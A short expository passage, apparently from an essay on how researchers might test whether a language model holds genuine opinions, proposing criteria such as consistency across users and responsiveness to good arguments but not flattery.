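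A test like this could distinguish between two models, or between two answers from the same model, since a model may remember one answer and work out the next. It couldn't show whether a model holds an opinion, which should outlast the conversation. For that, researchers would have to look for a state that makes the model say the same thing to different users, affects its advice on related questions, and changes in response to good arguments but not flattery. Some models may have such states about the height of Everest but not about capital punishment.
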